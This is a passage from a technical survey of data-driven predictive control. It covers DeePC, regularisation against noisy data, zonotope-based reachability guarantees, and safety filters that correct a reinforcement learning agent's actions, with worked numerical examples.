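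Suppose the true system, which the controller does not know, is y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t). Someone has recorded the inputs (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and the outputs (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1.125). With m = 1, n = 1 and L = 2, the minimum is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 steps, so this record is just long enough. Its input is also varied enough, because the depth-3 windows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are independent. The depth-2 matrices are:

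| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Next input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Present output | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Next output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

Suppose the output is 2 and the agent proposes the input −1. The controller searches for weights that reproduce these two values, such as (−1, 2, 0, 0). These weights give a present input of −1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = −1 and a present output of −1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. They predict a next output of −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is correct, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. They also set the next input to 0, which does not affect this prediction.

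The weights (0, 1.75, 1, −1) give the same inputs and present output, and they also predict 0. Only mL + n = 3 of the four windows are independent, so many sets of weights describe the same trajectory. If the data are exact, they all give the same next output.

If the recorded input had been 1 at every step, each window would contain two equal inputs, and so would every combination of windows. No weights could then represent an input of −1 followed by 0.

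Persistent excitation is sufficient but not necessary. Schoellig and colleagues show that the exact condition, for windows long enough to determine the state, is that the stacked input and output matrices have rank mL + n. In the example, the first three windows meet this condition, so four recorded steps would have been enough. An engineer can design a persistently exciting input before the experiment, but can check the rank only afterwards because it depends on the outputs.

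The windows can come from several short runs instead of one long one, provided the inputs across all the runs are varied enough. This helps when a system is unstable or a sensor sometimes drops out. Together, q runs must contain at least (m + q)(n + L) − q steps, and each run must last at least n + L steps. Two runs of the example system would need seven steps in total instead of five.

### The DeePC problem

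Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018), in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, turned the lemma into a controller. They use windows of length L = T_ini + N and split each one into a past part of T_ini steps and a future part of N steps. This divides the input matrix into U_p and U_f and the output matrix into Y_p and Y_f. At each time t, DeePC solves

minimise Σₖ ( ‖yₖ − rₜ₊ₖ‖²_Q + ‖uₖ‖²_R ) over k = 0 to N − 1
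subject to
- U_p g = u_ini and Y_p g = y_ini,
- U_f g = u and Y_f g = y,
- every uₖ and yₖ within its limits.

Here r is the desired output, and Q and R set the penalties on tracking errors and large inputs. The lists u_ini and y_ini hold the T_ini most recent inputs and outputs. As in MPC, the system carries out only the start of each plan.

The recent measurements take the place of a state estimate. Suppose the cart's only sensor measures its distance from the wall. A single reading of 6 m is consistent with a cart at rest or one approaching at 3 m/s, so windows with a one-step past could predict either a harmless future or a crash. Two readings and the motor force between them determine the speed. The system's *lag* is the smallest number of successive outputs that, together with the inputs between them, determines the state, and T_ini must be at least that long. The lag is never larger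 than n, so an upper bound on n is enough to choose both T_ini and the amount of data. If the engineer underestimates n and collects too little data, the matrices describe only a simpler approximation of the system.

Coulson and colleagues proved that DeePC chooses exactly the same inputs as MPC with a perfect model under these conditions:

- The system is linear, time-invariant and controllable, and neither the record nor the recent measurements contain noise.
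- The recorded input is persistently exciting of order T_ini + N + n, and T_ini is at least the lag.
- MPC starts from the true state, and both controllers have the same convex limits and the same costs, with every input costing something.

By the lemma, both problems then allow the same pairs of planned inputs and outputs. They also assign the same cost to each pair, and only one input plan has the lowest cost, so both methods choose the same plan. DeePC therefore satisfies constraints exactly as well as MPC with the correct matrices, but it shares MPC's weaknesses, such as planning too few steps ahead to detect a coming crash.

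### One wrong measurement

Suppose the sensor in the example had recorded 1.1 instead of 1. The wrong value appears twice in the table, as the present output of window 2 and the next output of window 1. The four windows are now linearly independent, so combinations of them can produce any four numbers. Adding c times (1, −0.227, 1, −1) to the weights leaves both inputs and the present output unchanged but raises the predicted next output by 0.111c.

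This makes an output constraint useless. Suppose the present output is 1, the limit is 1.2, and the tracking cost favours an input of 1. The true next output would be 1.5, which breaks the limit. But the weights (−2.18, 1.63, −3.18, 3.18) reproduce the present output of 1 and the input of 1, and they predict a next output of 1.2. The plan therefore passes the optimiser's constraint check, but the system violates the constraint when the input is applied. Suitable weights can bring the prediction down to 1.2 for any input, however large.

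The same happens in larger problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues note that noise typically gives the data matrix full rank, whereas noise-free data would have rank mL + n. As with the neural networks of the previous section, the optimiser exploits errors in its predictions, but here it can choose a convenient prediction even for an ordinary action.

Noise in the recent measurements can instead leave the optimisation with no solution. With the original, exact record, every combination of windows obeys y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t). If the latest readings are an output of 2, an input of −1 and then an output of 0.1 instead of 0, no weights can reproduce them.

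### Slack variables and regularisation

Coulson and colleagues therefore change the problem in two ways. They add a *slack variable* σ, which allows the combined windows to miss the recent outputs:

Y_p g = y_ini + σ.

They also add two penalties to the cost,

λ_g ‖g‖₁ + λ_y ‖σ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With a large enough λ_y, the slack stays at zero unless the equations have no solution without it. In the case of the noisy reading, a slack of 0.1 restores a solution.

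The penalty on g is a form of *regularisation*, which steers an optimiser towards simple solutions. The misleading weights in the example set the next input to 0, and their absolute values add up to 10.2. The smallest weights that reproduce the same present output and both inputs are (1, 0.91, 0, 0), with a sum of 1.9. They predict a next output of 1.55, which is close to the true value of 1.5 and correctly shows a violation. With a large enough λ_g, reducing the input therefore adds less to the objective than distorting the prediction.

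The penalty discourages distorted predictions but does not rule them out. If λ_g is too small, the optimiser may still choose them when they improve tracking enough, and if λ_g is too large, the controller becomes sluggish because large inputs also need large weights. Even the smallest weights leave some prediction error. If the sensor had recorded 0.9 instead of 1.1, these weights would have allowed an input of 0.716 under the limit of 1.2 (again with a next input of 0), and the true output would have been 1.216. Guaranteeing that the output stays within the limit requires a safety margin based on a bound on the noise.

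Another remedy is to replace the data matrix with the nearest matrix of lower rank, which filters out some of the noise. In Coulson and colleagues' preliminary simulations, the penalty on g was more effective and robust than this low-rank approximation, which needed separate tuning for each case to avoid unstable behaviour.

They tested regularised DeePC on a realistic quadcopter simulation with nonlinear dynamics and noisy sensors. The record contained 214 measurements, or about 21 seconds of flight under random rotor thrusts. This is the minimum for four inputs, 12 state variables and windows of 31 steps. The quadcopter had to keep each coordinate between −3 and 3. The comparison controller fitted a linear model with 12 state variables to the same kind of data and used it for MPC.

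Across 30 repetitions of a manoeuvre with different data and noise, DeePC consistently had lower cost and spent less time outside the limits. Coulson and colleagues suggest that DeePC may have done better because it chooses the model, the state estimate and the plan together. But as the example with the wrong measurement shows, an optimiser that can choose its model may choose one that makes a bad plan look safe. The penalty weights therefore matter a great deal, and in the drone tests they improved both cost and constraint satisfaction.

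### Terminal conditions without a state

The basic DeePC problem does not constrain where a plan ends, so nothing ensures recursive feasibility. MPC would require the plan to end in an invariant set, but DeePC has no explicit state, so it has to describe such a set using inputs and outputs.

Berberich, Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer proposed a terminal condition of this kind. *Data-Enabled Predictive Iterative Control* (Zhang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2024) describes it as requiring the last segment of the predicted trajectory to match the target. A whole segment has to match because a single output does not determine the state. If only a cart's position is measured, for example, the cart might pass through the target while still moving. If two successive positions are both at the target and the motor is off, the cart has stopped. The next plan can then reuse the old one and add another step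 at rest, as in the proof for the predictive safety filter.

The plan may need many steps to bring the system to a full stop, and each additional planning step requires m + 1 more recorded steps, according to the formula for T.

Zhang, Zuliani and colleagues reduce this burden with a larger terminal set built from past trajectories. Their method, DeePRC, is for tasks that a system repeats from the same starting point. It describes each moment by the most recent inputs and outputs, and counts a past run as safe if it stayed within the limits and reached the target. The terminal set contains every moment from the safe runs and every weighted average of those moments.

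For example, suppose that in one safe run a cart is 6 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and brakes at 0.5 m/s². In another safe run, it is 10 m away, moving at 4 m/s, and brakes at 1 m/s². Both runs end after four seconds with the cart stopped 2 m from the wall. A cart halfway between these states, 8 m away at 3 m/s, also stops after four seconds at 2 m if it brakes at the average rate of 0.75 m/s². This third run doesn't need to have been recorded, because in a linear system the average of two possible runs is also possible. If the limits are convex, the average of two permitted values is also permitted, so the average run is safe too.

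The set is therefore invariant, and Zhang, Zuliani and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for linear systems without noise. DeePRC needs one safe trajectory to start. In their simulated example, that trajectory was varied enough for plans of only eight steps. Adding small, deliberate disturbances to the input, and tightening the limits to allow for them, made 50-step plans possible by the second repetition. The cost then fell to 7.748, compared with 7.761 after four repetitions with eight-step plans, so the longer plans brought little benefit here.

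### Computing cost

DeePC has to find one weight for every recorded window at every time step, so more data make each decision slower. MPC avoids this because it compresses the data into a model before control begins.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues shrink the data matrix with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few combinations of windows that account for most of the data. In a simulated linear system, they replaced 371 windows with 64 combinations, the number required in theory (mL + n). The average computing time fell from 48 to 17 milliseconds per step, and the control cost hardly changed. When they kept the first 64 windows instead, the controller failed to regulate the outputs. In a simulated convoy of eight vehicles following a lead vehicle, they replaced 3,931 windows with 634 combinations, and the average computing time fell from 7.4 to 0.36 seconds per step.

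In *Learning-Based Efficient Approximation of Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) split the DeePC objective into the control cost and a score for how poorly a trajectory fits the recorded data. They train a small optimisation problem to approximate the score. The problem's size doesn't depend on the amount of training data, and using it made DeePC about five times faster in a simulation of four water tanks.

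Zhang, Drgona and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-DeePC*, removed the weights from the online problem altogether. They replace the equations that tie the plan to the data with penalties for breaking them. With Z for the matrices U_p, Y_p and U_f stacked together, and w for the recent measurements and planned inputs, the penalties are

(λ/2) ‖Zg − w‖² + (ρ/2) ‖Y_f g − y‖² + (λ_g/2) ‖g‖².

For any planned inputs and outputs, a formula gives the weights that minimise this sum. Substituting this formula into the cost leaves an optimisation problem in u and y alone, whose size does not depend on the length of the record. Most of the computation can be done once, before control begins.

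They compared solving times in three simulations:

| Average time per step (s) | Two water tanks | Rocket landing | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeePC controller | 1.35 | 0.023 | 22.1 |
| Penalised problem with weights | 0.23 | 0.0058 | 4.70 |
| Fast-DeePC | 0.012 | 0.0007 | 0.033 |

In the traffic task, two automated vehicles drove among six human-driven ones and had to keep a spacing of 5 to 40 m. Of these three, only Fast-DeePC was fast enough on average for the 0.05-second time step. It also avoided a collision with automatic emergency braking switched off, whereas the original controller needed 28 emergency interventions. This result comes from a single simulated disturbance. Speed does not explain the difference, because the two controllers solve different optimisation problems.

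The penalties also weaken the constraints. Fast-DeePC applies the output limits to y, but the prediction from the data is Y_f g, which can now differ from y. Zhang, Drgona and colleagues prove that the prediction lies within

√(2J/ρ)

of the permitted set, where J is the cost of any plan that meets the original equations and limits exactly. With J = 50 and ρ = 10,000, the prediction could exceed the limits by up to 0.1. The bound says nothing about how far the real output may differ from the prediction.

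### Is this control without a model?

Zhang, Drgona and colleagues call DeePC a model-free framework. Coulson and colleagues, who invented it, describe the Hankel matrix as a non-parametric predictive model. The disagreement is largely about terminology. DeePC does not estimate A, B, C or D, but it predicts the effects of actions, which the model-free methods described earlier generally do not. It also assumes that the system is linear or nearly linear, and that the engineer can bound the number of state variables.

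*Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2021) distinguishes indirect methods, which first identify a model and then design a controller for it, from direct methods, which go straight from data to control. It suggests that direct methods may perform better because they do not rely on a single identified model.

The distinction between direct and indirect methods is not always sharp. *Subspace predictive control*, an older indirect method, uses least squares to fit a formula that predicts future outputs from recent measurements and planned inputs. *Neural Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2024) notes that this method, like MPC, assigns exactly one predicted output to each input plan. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) cites an earlier finding that subspace predictive control is equivalent to DeePC, a direct method, when there is no noise.

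With noise, regularisation connects the two methods. For the example record with the value 1.1, least squares gives

next output = 0.462 × present output + 1.064 × present input − 0.018 × next input.

When the present output and input are both 1 and the next input is 0, the formula predicts 1.526. The weights with the smallest sum of squares give the same prediction. DeePC can choose a different prediction, but moving it by δ adds 246δ² to the sum of squares. Quadratic regularisation is therefore equivalent to fitting a model and penalising departures from its predictions. *On the equivalence of direct and indirect data-driven predictive control approaches* (2024) shows more generally that several direct methods are equivalent to an indirect method with a slack variable in its predictions.

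The penalty is smaller when the data are noisier. If the recording error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same departure would add about 24,000δ², a hundred times as much. A fixed λ_g therefore does less to prevent distorted predictions when the data are noisy, although the constraint needs more protection then. The penalty is also inversely proportional to the total squared error of the fit. That error grows as noisy data accumulate, so a λ_g that works for a short record may be too small for a long one.

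Identifying a model first has an advantage when the engineer knows its correct form. In the formula above, the next input appears to affect an output that comes before it, which is impossible. An engineer who knows this needs to fit only two coefficients, which leaves fewer ways for noise to distort the predictions. For the cart, known physics might reduce the problem to measuring the braking strength. An explicit model also needs less computation, which matters when there are many records or little computing power.

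A direct method is more attractive when the available model has the wrong form. In the quadcopter comparison, for example, the identified model was linear, but the drone's dynamics were not. That comparison does not show that DeePC would outperform a well-chosen nonlinear model. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* noted in 2021 that the field still lacked an analysis comparing the performance of direct and indirect methods.

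A direct method can also reintroduce a model when it sets safety margins. DeePRC tightens the limits during exploration, and this requires an estimate of how far a disturbance can push the system. One way to get this estimate, which Zhang, Zuliani and colleagues propose, is to compute matrices for the dynamics from the recorded windows.

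## How can constraints be guaranteed when the recorded data are noisy?

Even with regularisation, DeePC cannot guarantee that the output stays within its limits when the recorded data are noisy. If the engineer can bound the noise, the controller can instead work out every model that could have produced the data and accept a plan only if it is safe under all of them. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, developed the calculations for linear systems whose sensors measure the full state.

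### Every model that fits the record

Take the system from the previous section, now with noise in the dynamics:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The true values are a = 0.5 and b = 1, but the controller is given only the noise bound and two recorded transitions. In the first, x went from 1 to 0.55 with u = 0, so a = 0.55 − w, which lies between 0.45 and 0.65. In the second, x went from 0 to 0.95 with u = 1, so b lies between 0.85 and 1.05.

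Suppose the state is 2 and the agent proposes u = −1. The next state is 2a − b + w. Its lowest possible value is 0.9 − 1.05 − 0.1 = −0.25 and its highest is 1.3 − 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.55. This range is the *reachable set* after one step, which contains every state the system could be in.

For a second step with u = 0, the controller multiplies every state in this range by every possible a and adds the noise again. The resulting range is from 0.65 × (−0.25) − 0.1 = −0.2625 to 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.4575. If a and b were known exactly, the range would be −0.1 to 0.1 after the first step and −0.15 to 0.15 after the second, so most of the width comes from uncertainty about the model.

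### Zonotopes

With several state variables, intervals become sets in several dimensions, and the controller needs a way to store and combine them. A *zonotope* consists of a centre c and fixed vectors g₁ to g_p, called generators:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : every βᵢ between −1 and 1 }.

In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) turns it into a hexagon. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and puts their generators in one list. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021) report in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* that, with n state variables, the work for adding two sets grows in proportion to n for zonotopes but to 2ⁿ for general polytopes.

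A *matrix zonotope* is the same construction with matrices in place of vectors. It can hold a whole set of models [A B]. Let the columns of X₋ and U₋ be the recorded states and inputs, and let X₊ hold the states that followed. Any model that fits the data satisfies

X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋ + W

for some noise record W within the bound. Let M_w be the matrix zonotope of all such noise records, and let H be a matrix that gives the identity when X₋ stacked on U₋ multiplies it from the left. Multiplying the equation by H then isolates the model, [A B] = (X₊ − W)H. The set

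M_Σ = (X₊ − M_w)H

therefore contains every model that fits, including the true one. H exists if the stacked matrix has rank n + m, where m is the number of inputs, and an engineer can check this directly on the data. In the scalar example the stacked matrix is already the identity, so the model set has centre (0.55, 0.95) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

If R̂ₖ is the computed reachable set at step k, U_k the set of inputs the system may receive and Z_w the zonotope that bounds the noise, the next reachable set is

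R̂ₖ₊₁ = M_Σ (R̂ₖ × U_k) + Z_w,

where × pairs every state with every input. The recursion starts from a set that contains the initial state. Since M_Σ contains the true model, each computed set contains all states that the real system could reach.

### Zonotopic predictive control

*Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control using Reachability Analysis* (Alanwar, Stürz and Johansson, 2021) uses these sets in a predictive controller called ZPC. At each time step, ZPC starts from the latest measurement and searches for the input sequence that minimizes the control objective while keeping every predicted reachable set within the limits. Without noise, the model set shrinks to the single true model, and ZPC behaves exactly like MPC with that model.

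ZPC also allows for sensor noise v, but it requires a bound on Av, the sensor error after it passes through the unknown dynamics. An engineer needs some prior knowledge of A to supply that bound. Alanwar, Stürz and Johansson describe removing this assumption as an open problem.

Alanwar, Stürz and Johansson's safety theorem states that the system respects box-shaped limits at every step if the optimisation has a solution at every step, but it does not guarantee that a solution will exist. In the scalar example, suppose the state is 2 and the limits are −0.3 and 0.5. To keep the next state below 0.5 under every model, the input must be at most −1.059. To keep it above −0.3, the input must be at least −1.048. No input meets both conditions, although with the true a and b any input between −1.2 and −0.6 would be safe. Alanwar, Stürz and Johansson leave recursive feasibility to future work. *Safe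 Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same sets to filter a learning agent's actions, and falls back on a braking manoeuvre when no plan passes.

In a simulation, ZPC controlled a linear system with five state variables, using data from 400 steps of random input. Two robust MPC controllers that used the true model were run for comparison. All three kept the second state variable between 1.9 and 10, and ZPC tracked its target about as well as the others, though it was slightly more conservative. When the noise was ten times larger, more models fitted the data and the reachable sets grew, which affected performance.

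Computing time was a bigger problem. ZPC took 0.399 seconds per run on average, compared with 0.057 and 0.196 seconds for the model-based controllers. The system's time step was 0.05 seconds, so a real system would have advanced about eight steps before ZPC finished planning.

### Adding feedback to the plan

ZPC predicts how the system responds to a fixed list of inputs, so the plan doesn't account for later corrections. This makes the predicted range wide when errors can grow. Suppose the first transition had ended at 1.05 instead of 0.55, so that a lies between 0.95 and 1.15. If the system starts at exactly 0 and receives no input, the reachable set after ten steps is ±2.03, because it has to cover a = 1.15.

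Russo and Proutiere (2022), in *Tube-Based Zonotopic Data-Driven Predictive Control*, include the corrections in the prediction. They choose one nominal model from the set and plan a nominal path x̄ with inputs ū. The system then receives

u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where the matrix K pulls the state back towards the path. The deviation x − x̄ stays inside an error set E, which evolves as

Eₜ₊₁ = M_K Eₜ + M_Δ(x̄ₜ, ūₜ) + Z_w.

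M_K contains A + BK for every model in the set, and M_Δ contains the differences between those models and the nominal one. The path and its error sets form a *tube*, which must lie entirely within the state limits. The planned inputs must also leave room for the corrections. In the example, K = −1 reduces each deviation to at most 30% of its size at every step. If the nominal path stays at 0, the error set never exceeds ±0.143, so the planned inputs must stay at least 0.143 inside the input limits.

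K has to stabilise every model in the set, not just the nominal one. Checking the corners of a box around the model set can mean testing 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ models, which is about a billion for five state variables and one input. Russo and Proutiere therefore test K on randomly drawn models. If K stabilises all N of them and

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then with confidence 1 − δ it fails on at most a share ε of the models, weighted by the distribution from which they were drawn. Their settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 require 1,146 models. A K that fails on some of the rest would not make an accepted plan unsafe, since the error sets still cover the whole model set. But those sets could grow until no plan passes.

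Russo and Proutiere's argument for lasting feasibility also assumes that the first problem has a solution from every permitted state. Their own test system, a double integrator, does not meet this condition. Its position must lie between −8 and 0, its speed may reach 2 in either direction, and its inputs must lie between −1 and 1. At position 0 and speed 2, it leaves the permitted range on the next step whatever the input. A guarantee for such a system would need a smaller safe set of starting states.

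In the simulation, the controllers had 100 recorded steps and strong noise that always took one of its most extreme values. ZPC found no solution until Russo and Proutiere enlarged the permitted state set by about 25%. The tube-based controller managed with the original limits. They also measured the longest time their software needed to build the optimisation problem, in minutes:

| Steps planned ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
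|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPC | 0.02 | 1.02 | – | – | – |
| Tube-based | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 27.65 | – |
| Tube-based, simplified | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 7.16 |

A dash means the computation took more than 40 minutes or needed more than 35 GB of memory. The simplified version calculates only the latest disturbance exactly and replaces the effect of earlier ones with a fixed bound. These times cannot be compared with the 0.399 seconds above, which came from different software and a different system.

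The number of generators grows steeply because multiplying a set with q generators by a model set with p generators gives up to p + q + pq generators. With two state variables and one input, a model set needs six generators for its six matrix entries to vary independently. If the noise adds two more at each step, a set that starts from a single point has 8 generators after one step, 64 after two, 456 after three and 3,200 after four. Software can merge generators to reduce computation, but the resulting set covers a larger region.

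### Where the excess caution comes from

Everything above depends on the noise bound. A loose bound widens the predicted range in two ways, by enlarging the model set and by adding more uncertainty to each prediction. If the engineer in the scalar example had assumed |w| ≤ 0.2 to be careful, the range after one step would have been −0.65 to 0.95, twice as wide as before.

A bound that is too tight is worse. The actual noise in the two recorded transitions was 0.05 and −0.05. With an assumed bound of 0.02, the controller would estimate that a lies between 0.53 and 0.57 and b between 0.93 and 0.97, which excludes both true values. From x = 2 with u = −1, it would predict a next state between 0.07 and 0.23, but the true system without noise would go to 0, so the guarantee would fail without warning. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets*, a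 2026 extension of the tube-based method, still assumes that the noise bound, a zonotope containing all the noise, is known.

Predicted ranges can be wider than necessary, partly because the calculation treats related errors as independent. The two-step prediction had a lower end of −0.2625, which requires a = 0.45 in the first step and a = 0.65 in the second. But a is constant, and with the same value in both steps, the lowest reachable state is −0.2125. Standard zonotope arithmetic gives a still wider range, with a lower end of −0.2925, because it also treats the product of two uncertain factors as a third, independent factor.

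Sensor noise produces a similar effect in ZPC. A sensor error affects one reading and then disappears, but the recursion adds an allowance for it at every step. If a = 0.5 is known exactly and sensor errors never exceed 0.02, these allowances build up to 0.06 over a long plan, although the sensor can misread the final state by at most 0.02.

More data do not always shrink M_Σ, either. Suppose the system starts from x = 1 with u = 0 a second time and arrives at 0.47. This record alone puts a between 0.37 and 0.57, and combining it with the earlier range of 0.45 to 0.65 leaves 0.45 to 0.57. But the formula for M_Σ, with the pseudoinverse as the usual choice of H, averages the two records and gives 0.41 to 0.61. This range is as wide as the earlier one because the formula allows both noise values to be extreme in the same direction, which the records rule out.

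A *constrained matrix zonotope* adds equations between the factors βᵢ that exclude such impossible combinations. Alanwar and colleagues introduced it in their 2021 paper on reachability and also used it there to add prior knowledge, such as known bounds on entries of A and B. It can also show that a noise bound is too tight. With a bound of 0.02, one record would put a between 0.53 and 0.57 and the other between 0.45 and 0.49. These ranges do not overlap, so no model would fit. The drawback is the computation required, which *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (2026) describes as significant.

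Choosing a better H is an easier improvement. If one record starts from x = 1 and another from x = 4, both with u = 0, the pseudoinverse gives an error in a of ±0.029. Using only the second record gives ±0.025, because the same noise causes a smaller error in a when the state is larger. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (Xie, Raimondo and colleagues, 2026) computes an H that makes the generators smaller and also chooses the recorded inputs to be as informative as possible. In simulations of two systems, the combination significantly reduced conservatism compared with random inputs and the pseudoinverse.

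### Sampling errors instead of bounding them

The *scenario approach* does not need a bound on the noise. It requires the constraints to hold for many sampled errors instead of all possible errors, then calculates how likely an unsampled error is to cause a violation. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, July 2026) combines this approach with DeePC.

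Scenario-DeePC first runs ordinary regularised DeePC and stores the error between each measured output and the prediction made one step earlier. These errors include the effects of sensor noise, outside disturbances and inaccuracies in the prediction itself. To plan, the controller builds several sequences of errors, called scenarios, by drawing a stored error at random for each step. The predicted output plus the sampled error must stay within the limits in every scenario. For example, if the upper limit is 25 and three scenarios have errors of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 at a given step, the prediction for that step can be at most 24.7.

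The number of scenarios needed for the guarantee is

N_scen ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + n_opt),

where ε is the permitted probability of a violation, 1 − β is the confidence and n_opt is the number of free decision variables. In DeePC this last number equals the number of recorded windows, which was 961 and 176 for the two test systems. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.000001, they need 19,497 and 3,797 scenarios. At this ε, each extra recorded step adds another 20.

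The theorem also requires at least as many independent stored errors as scenarios. Errors close together in time can depend on each other, so Zieglmeier and colleagues kept only every third error for one of the two systems, a pair of water tanks. At 0.69 seconds per step, collecting 3,797 errors this way would take over two hours.

Zieglmeier and colleagues used only 50 and 20 scenarios in their main tests, with 400 and 40 stored errors, so the theorem does not cover their results. They rely on the simulations to show that far fewer scenarios can be enough.

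With enough scenarios, there is confidence 1 − β that a new sequence drawn from the stored errors would push the planned output outside the limits with probability at most ε. This guarantee does not cover an error larger than any stored one. It also does not cover an error that builds up over several steps, because the controller stores only one-step errors and draws them independently. The probability applies to a single plan, so it does not bound the number of violations over a whole run.

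When limits apply to individual outputs, as in the tests, the controller can tighten each limit by the largest stored error in that direction. This is simpler than sampling random scenarios, and it ensures that no sequence drawn from the stored errors can cause a violation. If the errors are independent and their distribution does not change, the probability that the next real error exceeds all 400 stored errors in a given direction is at most 1 in 401. Sampling 50 scenarios is less cautious because it often misses the largest errors.

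Scenario-DeePC always has a solution because it can widen the output limits when no plan meets them. A large enough penalty on widening them ensures that it does so only when necessary. This keeps the controller running, but this guarantee is weaker than recursive feasibility within the original limits.

The first test used a linear model of a Boeing 747 with sensor noise of 1% of each output's limit. The target lay at the edge of the permitted range for 200 steps. The second test used two simulated water tanks with nonlinear dynamics, and the controller kept replacing old errors with new ones. In an adaptive version of the aircraft test, the controller also kept replacing old errors with new ones while the noise level changed and a wind disturbance appeared.

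| Test near the limits | Violations, DeePC | Violations, Scenario-DeePC | Tracking error, DeePC | Tracking error, Scenario-DeePC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 82 | 0 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 1.08 / 0.80 |
| Aircraft, adaptive | 97 | 11 | 2.27 / 1.95 | 2.46 / 2.02 |
| Water tanks | 397 | 40 | 2.71 | 0.66 |

The aircraft's two tracking errors, for speed and climb rate, rose because the controller kept away from a target that lay on the limit. Away from the limits, the two controllers tracked about equally well. In the water tanks, ordinary DeePC had a systematic prediction error. The new controller used the stored errors to correct for it, which improved both safety and tracking. Zieglmeier and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply when the stored errors are updated during operation, so it does not cover the last two rows, whatever the number of scenarios.

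Ordinary DeePC was a weak baseline in these tests because it had no safety margin. When a controller aims exactly at a limit, noise will often push the system past it. A comparison with DeePC plus a fixed safety margin would show how much the sampling itself contributes, but Zieglmeier and colleagues did not include one.

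## How is data-driven predictive control attached to a reinforcement learning agent?

ZPC computes every action itself to follow a target. Selim and colleagues turned it into a safety filter for a learning agent by changing its objective. The filter still uses ZPC's reachable sets, but it searches for the action closest to the one the agent proposes. It can run from the first training step, when the agent's neural network still has random weights, and can stay in place after training.

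### The closest action with a safe plan

At each time step, the agent and the filter go through the following steps:

1. The agent observes the robot's state and its distance sensors, and proposes an action u_prop.
2. The filter searches for a plan that keeps every reachable set clear of obstacles.
3. If it finds one, the robot carries out the plan's first action. Otherwise the robot starts a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
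4. The agent receives its reward and trains on a batch of stored experience.

The search in step 2 solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖²
subject to, for every step i of the plan,
- R̂ᵢ₊₁ = M_Σ (R̂ᵢ × uᵢ) + Z_w + Z_v − Z_Av,
- uᵢ within its limits,
- R̂ᵢ₊₁ inside the obstacle-free region for that step,

where R̂₀ is the measured state. As in the previous section, M_Σ is the set of all models that fit the records and Z_w bounds the noise in the dynamics. Z_v and Z_Av bound the sensor noise before and after it passes through the dynamics. (The minus sign does not shrink the set, because subtracting a zonotope here means adding its mirror image.)

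In the scalar example from the previous section, suppose the state is 2, the agent proposes −1, and the state must not exceed 0.5 from the next step on. The proposal could take the state as high as 0.55, so the filter replaces it with the closest input that is safe under every model, about −1.06. The remaining planned inputs can be zero because a is at most 0.65 and the noise at most 0.1, so the state after 0.5 is at most 0.425.

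The correction was unnecessary, because with the true a and b the proposed −1 would have kept the state at or below 0.1. This matters little here, but if the actuator could not go below −1, the filter would find no plan and would start the backup manoeuvre. If further records lowered the upper bound on a from 0.65 to 0.62, the highest possible next state would be 0.49, and the filter would accept −1.

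To keep the search manageable when there are obstacles, the filter encloses each reachable set in a box and checks it against an upper and a lower limit for each state variable. The obstacle-free region at each step must therefore also be a box. A robot facing a pillar has free space on both sides, and the choice of boxes determines which side it may pass on. Selim and colleagues do not explain how to choose the boxes.

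### The safety theorem and its weak step

The theorem states that the robot is safe at every time step under these assumptions:

- The dynamics are linear, and the sensors measure the full state.
- The noise stays within known zonotopes.
- The robot starts in a safe state and has a braking manoeuvre.
- Every plan is longer than the number of steps the robot needs to stop.

The safety proof is by induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stay safe. Suppose it has a safe plan at step k and carries out the first action. If the filter finds a new plan at step k + 1, that plan is safe because the reachable sets contain every state the real robot could reach. If the filter finds none, the robot brakes. Selim and colleagues argue that braking is always possible because the plan from step k was long enough to include it.

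But even a plan that is long enough to include a stop may not include one, because the optimisation problem only requires the reachable sets to avoid obstacles and doesn't require the robot to be at rest at the end. Suppose a car is 4 m from a post, moving at 3 m/s, and needs 4.5 m to stop. The filter accepts a four-second plan that steers round the post. If the solver then fails at the next step and the backup brakes in a straight line, the car hits the post. Following the old plan would avoid the post, but nothing ensures the car is safe when that plan runs out.

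Requiring every plan to end with the robot stopped fixes this. If the filter finds no new plan, the robot can then follow the old one to its end. The same group had included this requirement in an earlier method, described below.

### Results on two simulated robots

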